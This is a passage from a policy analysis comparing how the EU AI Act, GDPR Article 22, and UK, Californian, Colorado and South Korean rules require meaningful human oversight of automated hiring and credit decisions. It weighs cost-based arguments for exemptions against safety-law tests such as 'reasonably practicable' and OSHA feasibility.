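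Only machinery was exempted, a change the European Commission had not proposed. Under the final text, almost none of the AI Act applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU's law on machine safety, by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and provide a consistent level of protection.

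On paper, this moves the oversight requirement for machines into machinery law. If the manufacturer that gave up on its animal-detecting safety camera revived the project, people would presumably still have to be able to oversee the camera.

The move has two weaknesses. First, if the Commission is late, AI in machines will be subject to neither the AI Act's requirements nor the machinery sector's own. Hacker and colleagues had suggested that any sector whose own law was not ready in time should fall back under the AI Act, but the regulation contains no such safeguard for machinery. Second, the Commission's instructions cover Article 14 but omit Article 26. A manufacturer will have to build a machine that people can oversee, but the factory that uses it will have no duty under the AI Act to assign someone competent to oversee it. Employers' general duties to keep workers safe may fill part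 of this gap.

Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed under the Act. For these products, the Commission can limit particular requirements, including Article 14, if the law covering the product protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must specify the cases where these limits apply by 2 August 2027, a year before the duties start. Either Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

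This is a test of equivalent safety, like the one for lights on trucks, but it compares two laws instead of two devices. For human oversight, the Commission would have to find something in medical-device law that serves the same purpose as Article 14, such as a requirement that a radiologist can recognise the software's limits and reject its output. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that existing product laws contain no safeguards specific to AI. If he is right, the Commission will struggle to justify relaxing Article 14. This provision does not let the Commission relax Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign trained overseers.

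Industry may gain more from a new definition, which is permanent, than from the delay. AI in a product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the amended Act excludes software used only for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or quality control. In a lift, the definition would cover software that stops the doors from closing on someone, but normally not software that shortens waiting times. Software whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component whatever its purpose. The change seems reasonable because it concentrates oversight where people could get hurt.

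Other requests partly succeeded. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to end duplicate impact assessments, and the amended Act lets companies reuse relevant parts of the assessment they already make under data protection law. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted to abolish a registration duty, but the legislators only shortened it.

### The same software, a month apart

The delay also affects which systems will be covered after 2027. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. This rule was in the original Act, but its cut-off date moves with the deadline, so companies have sixteen more months to put a hiring or credit system on the market and keep it outside the duties.

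The rule covers a "type and model", not just the copies a company has already sold. If a provider lawfully supplies one copy before the deadline, it can go on selling the same design afterwards. Suppose two companies offer identical software that ranks job applicants:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| First sale in the EU | 15 November 2027 | 15 December 2027 |
| Must the provider design it for human oversight? | No | Yes |
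| Must an employer that uses it assign competent overseers? | No | Yes |
| What if a shop chain buys it in 2030? | Still no duties, if the design is the same | All duties apply |
| What if the provider significantly redesigns it in March 2029? | All duties apply from then on | The duties already apply |
| What if the provider intends it for public authorities? | Provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 | All duties apply from the start |

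A woman returning from parental leave applies for jobs at two shops in 2028, and both systems rank her too low because of the gap in her CV. Only the shop with System B must have someone trained to notice such mistakes and with the authority to correct them. Discrimination and data protection law apply to both shops, but she may never find out why neither called her.

Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, also used hiring software as her example when she told Soares that such systems could remain outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 would never have to comply. That may be too pessimistic, because AI changes so quickly that most companies selling a hiring tool in 2027 will have to redesign it by 2032 to keep their customers.

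Whether a system keeps its protection depends on what counts as a significant change, which is unclear for software. The recitals protect a system "as long as the design" is unchanged, while the article removes the protection only after a significant change. The article should prevail, since recitals are not binding, but it leaves unclear whether retraining a model every three months is significant. The Commission has promised guidelines on "substantial modification", a closely related term in the Act. Until they appear, the provider of System A has a reason to leave a flaw unfixed, because a thorough repair might make the system subject to the whole Act. Even adding better tools for human reviewers might count as a redesign.

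The rule makes more sense for physical products. A manufacturer can't easily rebuild thousands of lifts that were legal when it sold them. A company that runs hiring software on its own servers can update every customer's system at once, so it needs the exemption much less.

Vranken and Lagodinsky also feared that companies would rush risky systems to market before the deadline. The incentive is real but may be modest. The 2021 study estimated that the five requirements cost about €29,000 a year. At that rate, a provider that sells an unchanged system for four years would avoid about €117,000, including €31,000 for human oversight. That could tempt a small firm with a nearly finished product, but a botched launch would probably cost a large firm more than that.

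### Would the duties have protected anyone in 2026?

The EDPB, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, supported the aim of making the Act easier to apply but said that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to the National Law Review, they accepted that there were objective reasons for a delay but asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they also questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty, and recalled that they had objected in 2021 to exempting systems already on the market. The final text addresses their concern about the movable deadline but not their objection to the exemption.

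Others attacked how the Commission had prepared the change. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options worth comparing. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, called this unacceptable because the changes had far-reaching consequences. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticised one-sided estimates of the savings.

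They have a good case. The Commission's staff examined the proposal's effects, and initial estimates put the possible savings at €297 million to €433 million. But apart from its consultations, the Commission relied mainly on its own analysis. A lender that makes a million credit decisions a year makes about 1.3 million in sixteen months. If 2% are wrong, that is nearly 27,000 mistakes. A proper assessment would have estimated how many of these overseers might have prevented. The number could have been small, given how badly some reviewers perform, but then the Commission could have used it to defend the delay.

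Critics also thought the Commission had listened mostly to companies. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 69% of its meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% were with non-governmental organisations. At one event, the organisers polled participants on which rules were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". That question, like OSTP's in the United States, was unlikely to produce evidence about the people the rules protect. The companies' complaint about standards could still be valid despite their greater access, and the data protection authorities partly shared it.

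Defenders of the delay reply that a duty doesn't protect anyone if companies can't carry it out. William Fry argues similarly that the delay prevents a period in which companies must comply but have no standards to follow. This is partly right for Article 14. If providers have to guess what "effective" oversight means and no authority exists to correct them, some will add a confirmation button and treat that as sufficient. Their customers might then trust the system more than they should.

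Standards make it easier for a company to prove that it complies, but the Act doesn't forbid complying without them. A loan officer with time, training and the power to reverse a refusal could have helped applicants in August 2026, even if nobody could certify her work. The legislators could also have started the duties on time and suspended the fines, which would have protected companies that made an honest attempt to comply. Hacker and colleagues had proposed something similar, with enforcement starting a year after the duties.

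The reply also depends on using the extra time well. Companies told Hacker and colleagues that some standards would take at least twelve months to put into practice. If such a standard for hiring or credit is published after 2 December 2026, it will come too late for those companies to meet the new deadline, and in 2027 they will be able to repeat the argument that won them the first delay.

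## Rules that apply only when no human decides

A company doesn't need a waiver or a delay if its software falls outside a law's definitions. Many laws on automated decisions apply only where a machine decides "solely" by itself or "substantially" replaces a person. A company can avoid such a law by involving an employee in the decision, so the cost of compliance depends on how much that employee has to do.

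Suppose a shop chain uses software to rank job applicants, and the software puts a woman near the bottom because it mistakes her parental leave for unemployment. A recruiter looks at her rank for ten seconds, doesn't open her CV, and clicks "reject". Whether the click helps the employer escape depends on the law:

| Law | Hiring decisions it covers | Effect of the ten-second click |
|---|---|---|
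| EU: Article 22 of the GDPR | Those based "solely" on automated processing | The employer can argue that a person decided, but the argument is weak |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Those without "meaningful human involvement" | None, because a glance is not meaningful |
| California: privacy regulations | Those where technology replaces or "substantially" replaces a person | Probably none, because the recruiter analysed nothing |
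| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189 | Those that software materially influences | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Those where AI poses serious risks to people's rights | Unclear, but the click is not an automatic way out |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Those made with software intended to evaluate candidates | None |

### "Solely" in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and rest "solely" on automated processing. AK Europa describes it as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on either of these exceptions must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

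The article does not define "solely". If any click counted as human involvement, companies could avoid the ban at almost no cost. The UK had the same wording until 2026, and its data protection regulator, the ICO, never accepted that any click was enough. The ICO notes in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, that its guidance on the old article already ruled out a "rubber stamp".

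The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held, as Baum and Laux note, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could have said that it made no decision, the lender could have said that a person made it, and nobody would have had to explain the score to the applicant.

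The same reasoning could apply to a ranking, since a recruiter who rejects someone after ten seconds has drawn strongly on the ranking. But the SCHUFA case concerned a score from a separate company, and Baum and Laux leave open when a ranking legally counts as a decision.

In November 2025, alongside its plan to delay the AI Act, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would state when companies may automate decisions, whereas the current text starts from a ban. It would also let a company use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so the shop chain would not have to show that its staff couldn't have read the applications. Industry groups welcomed this as protection against overreach by regulators.

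National governments were less keen. In February 2026 they began examining the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise no longer contained the change to Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes the two halves of the Commission's package as having then "diverged sharply". Legislators settled the AI half in May. The GDPR half is still pending, so Article 22 keeps its old wording.

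### The United Kingdom allows automation with safeguards

The UK went further than the Commission proposed when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise, a company may automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

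These safeguards apply whenever there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Under the draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should have training, authority and the relevant information, and must be able to change the outcome before it affects the person. The ICO expects such a review for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. If the hypothetical lender from earlier were British, it would have to provide the safeguards for the 94% of decisions its staff don't review.

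The ICO's hiring report describes a case much like the ten-second click. Software marks candidates red, amber or green, and a manager concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to make each one. Successful candidates in the same round may have had a genuine human review.

The ICO based the report on conversations with over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported decisions, but the ICO concluded that in practice employers were using them to make solely automated decisions. The ICO does not say how many did so. The employers volunteered to talk, so they may not be typical. Those with something to hide would presumably have been less willing.

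British organisations mainly complained of uncertainty. Participants in an ICO roundtable wanted clear guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement, and they are still waiting for the final version. The ICO had planned to finish its guidance in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Mondaq expects a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, to take effect no earlier than 2027.

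The Act also lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular arrangement does or does not involve a person meaningfully. A future government could therefore exempt decisions that a person approves with a ten-second click, without amending the Act.

### California removed "facilitate"

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, first proposed a much wider rule. Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that the November 2024 draft covered technology used to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. The draft would have covered an employer whose recruiter read every CV carefully, if an automated ranking substantially facilitated her decision.

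Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to avoid stifling the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. Reed and Favagehi report that in May 2025 the agency published amendments that focused the definition on replacing human decisions. A company now "substantially" replaces a person if it uses the technology's output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker, involvement requires that the reviewer know how to interpret the output, have the authority to change the decision, and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, which a recruiter who never opened the CV has not done.

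Some commenters still thought the definition too broad, but the CPPA disagreed. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, worried instead that companies would claim to have people monitoring decisions when they did so "in name only". The three conditions formally rule this out, but the employer is the first to decide whether it meets them, and an applicant who never learns that software ranked her can't easily object.

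The narrower definition does have an advantage for applicants, because careful review now exempts an employer from the rules. Under the first draft, the rules would have applied anyway, so an employer had no legal reason to pay for careful review.

The agency also halved its estimate of what the rules would cost businesses over ten years, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the agency's head, Tom Kemp, attributed the fall to the final changes. But the estimate also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and the agency narrowed other parts of the rules, so the fall doesn't show how much the new definition saved companies, let alone how much human review would have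 cost them.

According to the National Law Review, businesses must comply with the automated-decision rules by 1 January 2027. People will then be able to opt out of automated decisions in certain contexts and ask how a company used the technology.

### Colorado kept human review and dropped paperwork

The projection of 40,000 lost jobs concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The state first postponed it from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler). A federal court then blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

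Lathrop GPM reports that businesses had criticised the 2024 Act's broad risk-management duties and its impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists impact assessments among the requirements that the new law removes. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, still lets a person who suffers an adverse decision request "an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration of the consequential decision".

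The company has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the new law does not define. The 2024 Act would have required human review on appeal where it was technically feasible, so the legislature replaced a technical limit with an economic one.

The reviewer needs training, the authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the software's output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and may not "default to the system output". For the woman with the parental leave, that evidence would include her CV, so another ten-second look at her rank would not be enough.

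The law also covers decisions that are not made solely by software. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people, so the first recruiter's click doesn't change whether it applies. The employer must tell the woman within 30 days what role the software played and what rights she has, which makes her more likely to ask for a review.

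Enforcement is weaker. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and a company gets 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The attorney general must also adopt rules on human review by 1 January 2027, which could clarify what is commercially reasonable.

### South Korea looks at the risk

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, regulates "high-impact" AI in listed areas, including hiring. Operators of these systems must provide a way for people to intervene and supervise (Cooley, 2026). The draft rules for deciding whether a system is high-impact referred to the sector, the severity and frequency of the risks, earlier assessments, expert advice and other relevant data (CCIA, 2025).

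Human involvement is not on that list, although a company could presumably offer it as evidence that the risk is small. *How to Screen for High-Impact AI in Korea*, a practitioner's checklist, advises companies to record how they use the output in a real decision, and the recruiter's click would be one of several facts in that record.

CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asked for a definition limited to systems intended for high-risk uses. It also wanted a safe harbour for companies that reasonably misjudge their status while awaiting an official answer, and a pause in enforcement of at least six months and preferably a year. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) also criticised the law's broad definitions. The government planned to delay fines by at least a year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which was close to the pause CCIA wanted.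 The science ministry adopted revised guidelines on high-impact AI on 29 January (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*).

South Korean critics pointed to another definition, under which the government's decree classes some organisations that use AI as mere "users" with no duties. If the shop chain is one of them, this law doesn't require it to supervise the ranking, however risky the software is. CCIA also objected to how the draft divided responsibility, but it wanted to shift duties from companies that develop AI to those that deploy it.

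South Korea's privacy law depends much more on whether a person takes part in the decision. Since March 2024, people have been able to refuse important decisions made by "fully automated" systems, or demand an explanation of them, according to Hwawoo (2024). An employer therefore has an obvious reason to present a recruiter's click as a human decision.

### Small tasks under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies software by its intended use, so the recruiter's behaviour on a given day makes no difference. But Article 6(3) takes a system with one of the listed sensitive uses out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and is intended for one of four limited jobs:

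- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment.

A ranking tool is not exempt just because a recruiter makes the final choice, as the Commission's examples showed. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted by the law blog Data Protection Report), because it doesn't change what the system is for. The person's role can still help show that the software does only preparatory work.

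A tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of skills may be exempt, while one that works out the skills itself is not. Software that schedules interviews or extracts details from CVs can also be exempt. If such software records the leave of the woman in the example as unemployment, and a recruiter trusts the record, an exempt tool could have caused the mistake. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of the four jobs.

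A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, which will give authorities a list of systems whose providers exempted them. An exempt tool that reads CVs needs an entry, but a tool that checks job descriptions for discriminatory wording does not, because the Commission doesn't place it among the sensitive uses. An employer that decides Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply to its hiring does not have to register that decision.

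### Would ordinary software be caught?

Industry's best argument for narrow definitions is that broad ones can cover almost any office software. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by exam mark arguably "facilitates" a hiring decision. Colorado's law starts from an equally broad definition. It includes any computation on personal data whose output helps to "guide, or assist" a decision about someone, which would cover a calculator that adds up test scores.

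Colorado's legislators evidently took the problem seriously, because they excluded calculators, databases and spell-checkers by name. They also excluded spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning, and tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for administrative review. CCIA had a similar worry about South Korea, where general-purpose AI might count as high-impact because of one risky use among many harmless ones.

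Colorado's approach is better than exempting every decision in which a person takes part, because it exempts the calculator without exempting a ranking system that a recruiter never questions. But a spreadsheet can do the same harm as machine learning. If its formula deducts ten points for every long gap between jobs, the woman ends up near the bottom again, and Colorado's rules may not apply.

The ICO's draft guidance leaves a similar gap. Under the guidance, a system does not make a decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An employer could perhaps argue that a rule rejecting anyone with a six-month gap in employment is just as simple. Discrimination law would still apply, but the woman might have no right to a human review.

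### What each wording rewards

Suppose the shop chain receives 10,000 applications a year and rejects 9,000, and a recruiter costs €40 an hour. If the chain lets the software decide, one in twenty of the rejected applicants asks for a review, which takes an hour. The employer can choose between three policies:

| What the employer does | Yearly cost | If any human involvement exempts it | If only meaningful involvement exempts it |
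|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at each application for ten seconds | €1,100 | Exempt | Must also review on request, for €19,100 in total |
| Reviews each application for six minutes | €40,000 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Lets the software decide and reviews on request | €18,000 | Complies | Complies |

If a law exempts decisions with any human involvement, the cheapest policy by far is to have someone glance at each one. The 2025 UK Act has such a provision for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives a human no "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so a decision doesn't count as entirely automated if a reviewer has that opportunity but never uses it.

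If only meaningful involvement counts, the employer gains nothing by paying for the glance, because it still has to offer reviews. The cheapest lawful policy then costs €18,000 instead of €1,100, or €40,000 if the law bans full automation, as Article 22 does outside its exceptions. The UK's reform therefore saves this employer €22,000 and removes much of its reason to pretend that a human decides. Applicants lose the review before rejection, which may be worth little given how often reviewers defer to software, but they get one afterwards if they ask.

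Some evidence suggests that companies respond to these incentives. In a 2024 government survey, only 1% of UK businesses said they used automated decision-making, and the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support". The ICO infers that many of these systems keep people involved, but its own findings on hiring suggest that some of the labels are wrong, though employers may believe them. In a survey of companies that use AI, 84% said they check its output, but that could include companies whose recruiters only glance at a score.

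An employer can still cheat under the stricter wording by describing glances as meaningful reviews, which saves about €16,900 a year. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, a fine has to exceed €1.69 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the chance is 50%, about €34,000 is enough. Keeping records is a cheap way to raise the chance of getting caught. The ICO wants companies to record how a person took part in each decision, and Colorado requires them to keep for three years the records needed to show compliance. Neither specifically asks for a record of how long the recruiter had the CV open, which hiring software could log automatically.

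## Should commercial viability count?

A company might prove all four premises of the cost argument: the human work grows with use, paying for it would close the service, the closure would harm users more than the reviewers protect people, and no cheaper safeguard would be adequate. The regulator would still need a reason to treat the closure as its concern, since businesses often close and governments rarely suspend a law to save one.

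The best reason to count commercial viability is that users would be worse off if a product were withdrawn. On this reasoning, viability matters only as evidence that users would lose the product's benefits, and the company's lost profit doesn't count. A public hospital that had to withdraw a useful tool because it couldn't pay people to supervise it would have an equally good claim to an exemption, although it has no profit to lose.

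"We can't afford to comply" can also describe very different situations. Suppose the hypothetical lender, which makes a million credit decisions a year, has €200 million in revenue and €20 million in profit. If each decision costs €4 to review, its profit falls to €16 million and the business remains healthy. If each review costs €25, the lender loses €5 million a year at its present prices. That loss is about €7 for each of the 700,000 loans it approves, so a modest fee might keep the service viable.

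Rules that nobody can meet at any price are rarer. Fruits and colleagues come close to describing one when they write that deep neural networks don't produce the clear reasons that US law requires lenders to give for refusing a loan. But they also say that lenders can use simpler models or build tools that explain the complex ones. The law may prevent lenders from using some software, perhaps including the most accurate, but they can still lend.

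### Proportionality in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention profit, but it leaves room to argue about how burdensome oversight should be. In the European Commission's edition, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system, and the system must enable its overseers to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate". A lender could use this wording to argue that a €50 advance needs lighter oversight than a mortgage because a mistake does less harm, but it would struggle to use it to seek lighter oversight of mortgages on the grounds that its margins are thin.

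The word "proportionate" might allow some arguments about cost, since EU courts generally ask whether a burden goes further than its aim requires. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes criteria for adjusting human oversight to the severity and uncertainty of a risk, and links them to the "reasonably practicable" test in safety law. Proportionality can reduce the measures required, but people must still be able to oversee the system effectively. Article 14 also makes a small allowance for impossibility, because providers must build measures into the system only "when technically feasible" and can leave others to the deployer.

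Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. It exempts uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

A company can't invoke this exemption for itself. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses facial recognition to find banned fans and gets 60 matches on a busy day. If each second check takes a minute, the 60 checks cost about €40 in total, which the stadium must pay even if the event loses money. A police force can skip the second check only if a law allows it, and the rest of Article 14 still applies to its system.

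The exemption is hard to justify given the risk, since a false match can lead to an arrest. Its defenders could reply that police sometimes have to act quickly and that they follow other procedures before charging anyone. The legislators also made the ordinary rule cheaper to follow. According to the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may include the system's operator, and automatic logs can be enough to record their checks. It also says that the requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays". A company could cite that sentence in a complaint about paperwork, but it would still need the second person.

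### What safety law counts as too expensive

British workplace safety law weighs cost openly. Employers must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", and they may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test comes from a 1949 case about the roof of a mine. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, tells its inspectors to apply it with a bias towards safety. In the notation of the break-even rule, a company could refuse to pay for a review only if

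r > D × p × c × H

D is a "disproportion factor" that starts at about 1 and rises with the risk. If a wrongly refused loan costs the applicant €800, the software errs in 2% of cases, and poor reviewers correct 5% of its errors, each €4 review prevents an average of €0.80 of harm. The reviews would end under the break-even rule. Under the British test, they would end if D were 3 but continue if D were 10.

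HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people. Eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283 over 25 years. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate it. A lending mistake is much less serious, so a factor of 10 would be hard to defend for the loan.

HSE's guidance bars inspectors from considering whether a company can afford a measure, or "the financial viability of a particular project". HSE wants companies to compete on equal terms, so a struggling company has the same duty as a rich one. A company may count money, time and lost productivity as costs, but it must subtract whatever the measure saves. By the same rule, a lender that put the cost of human review at €4 would have to deduct any losses its reviewers prevented by stopping bad loans. A company also cannot use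 a cost-benefit analysis to escape a duty that a statute imposes outright, which would rule out a cost defence against a strict sign-off rule.

HSE allows one exception. If a business could not achieve its "very essence or ethos" without a particular design, HSE says it could not reject the design in a way that stopped the business. The company would still have to reduce the design's risks as far as reasonably practicable, and HSE expects such cases to be rare. A robotaxi company could perhaps argue that putting a human driver in every car would defeat the purpose of its business. A lender would find it harder to argue that it could not lend with loan officers involved.

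Other critics find the test too lenient. Because it is flexible, how well it protects people depends on how the courts apply it. ETUI-REHS, a trade union research institute, describes a British case in which two workers were electrocuted when the tower they were moving touched overhead cables. The courts acquitted their employer because he had done what was reasonably practicable. The institute thought this fell far short of the minimum EU law required, since the employer apparently had no duty to organise the site to avoid an obvious danger.

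HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines, which date from 2001 and were never binding on courts. They cover health and safety rather than credit or jobs. They are still useful here because they show that a regulator can take cost seriously for decades while refusing to consider a company's profits.

American law on toxic substances at work, which requires protection "to the extent feasible", is stricter about cost in one way and more lenient in another. In 1981, textile companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule that the benefits of a limit on cotton dust had to bear a reasonable relationship to its cost. The court refused, because "feasible" means "capable of being done" and Congress had already put workers' health first. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had chosen a limit for yarn mills at which about 13% of workers would still develop lung disease, compared with 25% at the industry's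 preferred limit. It had rejected the union's tighter limit because mills could not technically meet it.

Economic feasibility still matters, but mostly for whole industries. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, an OSHA limit may ruin "some marginal firms" but may not threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure. OSHA presumes that a limit is feasible if it costs less than 1% of an industry's revenue and less than 10% of its profit. If the hypothetical lender were typical of its industry, reviewing every decision would cost 2% of revenue and 20% of profit, so it would fail this first screen. Reviewing a sample and hearing appeals would cost €838,000, or 0.4% of revenue and 4% of profit, and would pass.

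Failing OSHA's screen only leads to a closer look at the industry. When OSHA limited hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen, compliance costs exceeded the profit threshold in 22 industries. Many of them could drop the operations that caused those costs. OSHA examined the six industries that depended most on chromium and found the limit feasible for them too.

OSHA's treatment of cadmium is the better model for AI. Where compliance would have cost an industry at least 20% of its profit, OSHA allowed more cadmium in the air but required respirators, so that workers would not breathe in more than the general limit. A regulator could similarly let the lender review a random sample of decisions instead of every one, provided it also offered quick appeals and compensation.

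In the United States, an individual employer can sometimes argue that it cannot afford required safety controls, but it has to produce evidence. In one case, OSHRC, the commission that hears appeals over workplace safety citations, upheld a judge who had found that a company's finances did not show the controls to be unaffordable or likely to bankrupt it.

The four tests allow a company to plead quite different things:

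| Rule | "Nobody could do this" | "Our service would lose money" | "We would earn less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | Only against building a measure into the system | No, but lower risk can justify lighter oversight | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | No, but a law can lift the second check for police and border uses | No | No |
| British "reasonably practicable" test | Yes | No, but the measure's cost counts if grossly disproportionate to the risk | No |
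| US limits on toxic substances | Yes | Mainly if the whole industry is in danger | No |

None of them accepts lower profit as a reason by itself. Colorado's new AI law comes closest, because it requires human review only where that is "commercially reasonable".

### A diagnostic tool that doctors can't keep up with

The strongest reason to make an exception to a rule is that delay can kill people. Fruits and colleagues cite an AI system from Johns Hopkins University that detected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, nearly six hours earlier than traditional methods and reduced deaths by 20%. If a rule keeps a system like that out of hospitals, the patients who die as a result won't know that the rule contributed.

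The example doesn't show that human oversight causes such delays. Fruits and colleagues use it to criticise Medicare, which pays for clinicians' time but has no clear way to pay for an algorithm's analysis. Early detection also saves lives only if a clinician then starts treatment.

A thought experiment strengthens the argument. Suppose 100,000 people a year need a scan, and 500 of them have cancer. Clinics can pay doctors to read only 20,000 scans. A doctor finds 85% of cancers, an AI tool finds 90%, and the two together find 95%. If a doctor must read every scan, the clinics can serve only 20,000 patients and find 95 of the 100 cancers among them. If the tool reads the scans alone, the clinics can serve everyone and find 450 cancers. Requiring a doctor therefore leaves 355 more cancers undetected, even though it improves care for each patient who gets a scan.

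This supports relief from sign-off, and a regulator would need a very good reason to refuse it. But it doesn't support removing the doctors. If the tool flags 5,000 scans, the doctors can check all of them and still have time to read 15,000 others, which would catch some of the tool's misses and show how often it fails. Article 14 would probably allow this arrangement already. The case for relief also depends on the tool being better than doctors in these clinics, which someone would have to establish first.

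Public Citizen argues that harm from unregulated AI makes people distrust the technology and slows its adoption. Companies might find this argument more persuasive than an appeal to rights. In a survey it cites, 59% of US adults were sceptical that the industry would regulate AI responsibly. A tool for detecting cancer can't help patients who refuse to use it. However, the survey doesn't show that requiring a doctor's signature would make people less sceptical.

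### Small firms and foreign competition

Fruits and colleagues' complaint about fixed costs is also an argument that regulation favours large companies. They cite an estimate by the think tank ITIF that differing state privacy laws would cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses paying at least $200 billion, or about a fifth. Whether that share is unfair depends on how much of total business small firms account for.

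The argument from compliance cost is good for documentation and certification but weak for human review. A small lender pays roughly the same €4 per review as a large one, and a wrongful refusal hurts an applicant equally whichever lender issues it. Governments could help small firms with free templates, shared software for reviewers or cheaper certification while keeping the same standard of protection for everyone.

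Another argument is that strict rules drive activity abroad. Marr makes a version of it about the most advanced AI in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, arguing that the technology would "leap ahead in China" if politicians ordered the leading Western companies to stop. This may be right about a general halt, but it applies poorly to AI used in lending and hiring, because the AI Act covers systems supplied in the EU wherever the provider is based. A company can't escape the Act by moving its engineers to Singapore and selling the same software in Paris.

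A company could stop selling in Paris, and studies of the GDPR suggest that some would. Europeans would then lose the service, and the regulator should count that as a loss to users. The work most likely to move abroad is the reviewing, as Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines shows. Marr's own conclusion, that no single country can control AI, favours international agreement more than national exemptions.

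### A profitable lender that ruins sixty people

Public Citizen objects to waivers mainly because they serve companies "at the expense of the public". A company with a waiver saves the money it would have spent on reviewers, and the mistakes those reviewers would have caught harm people outside the company.

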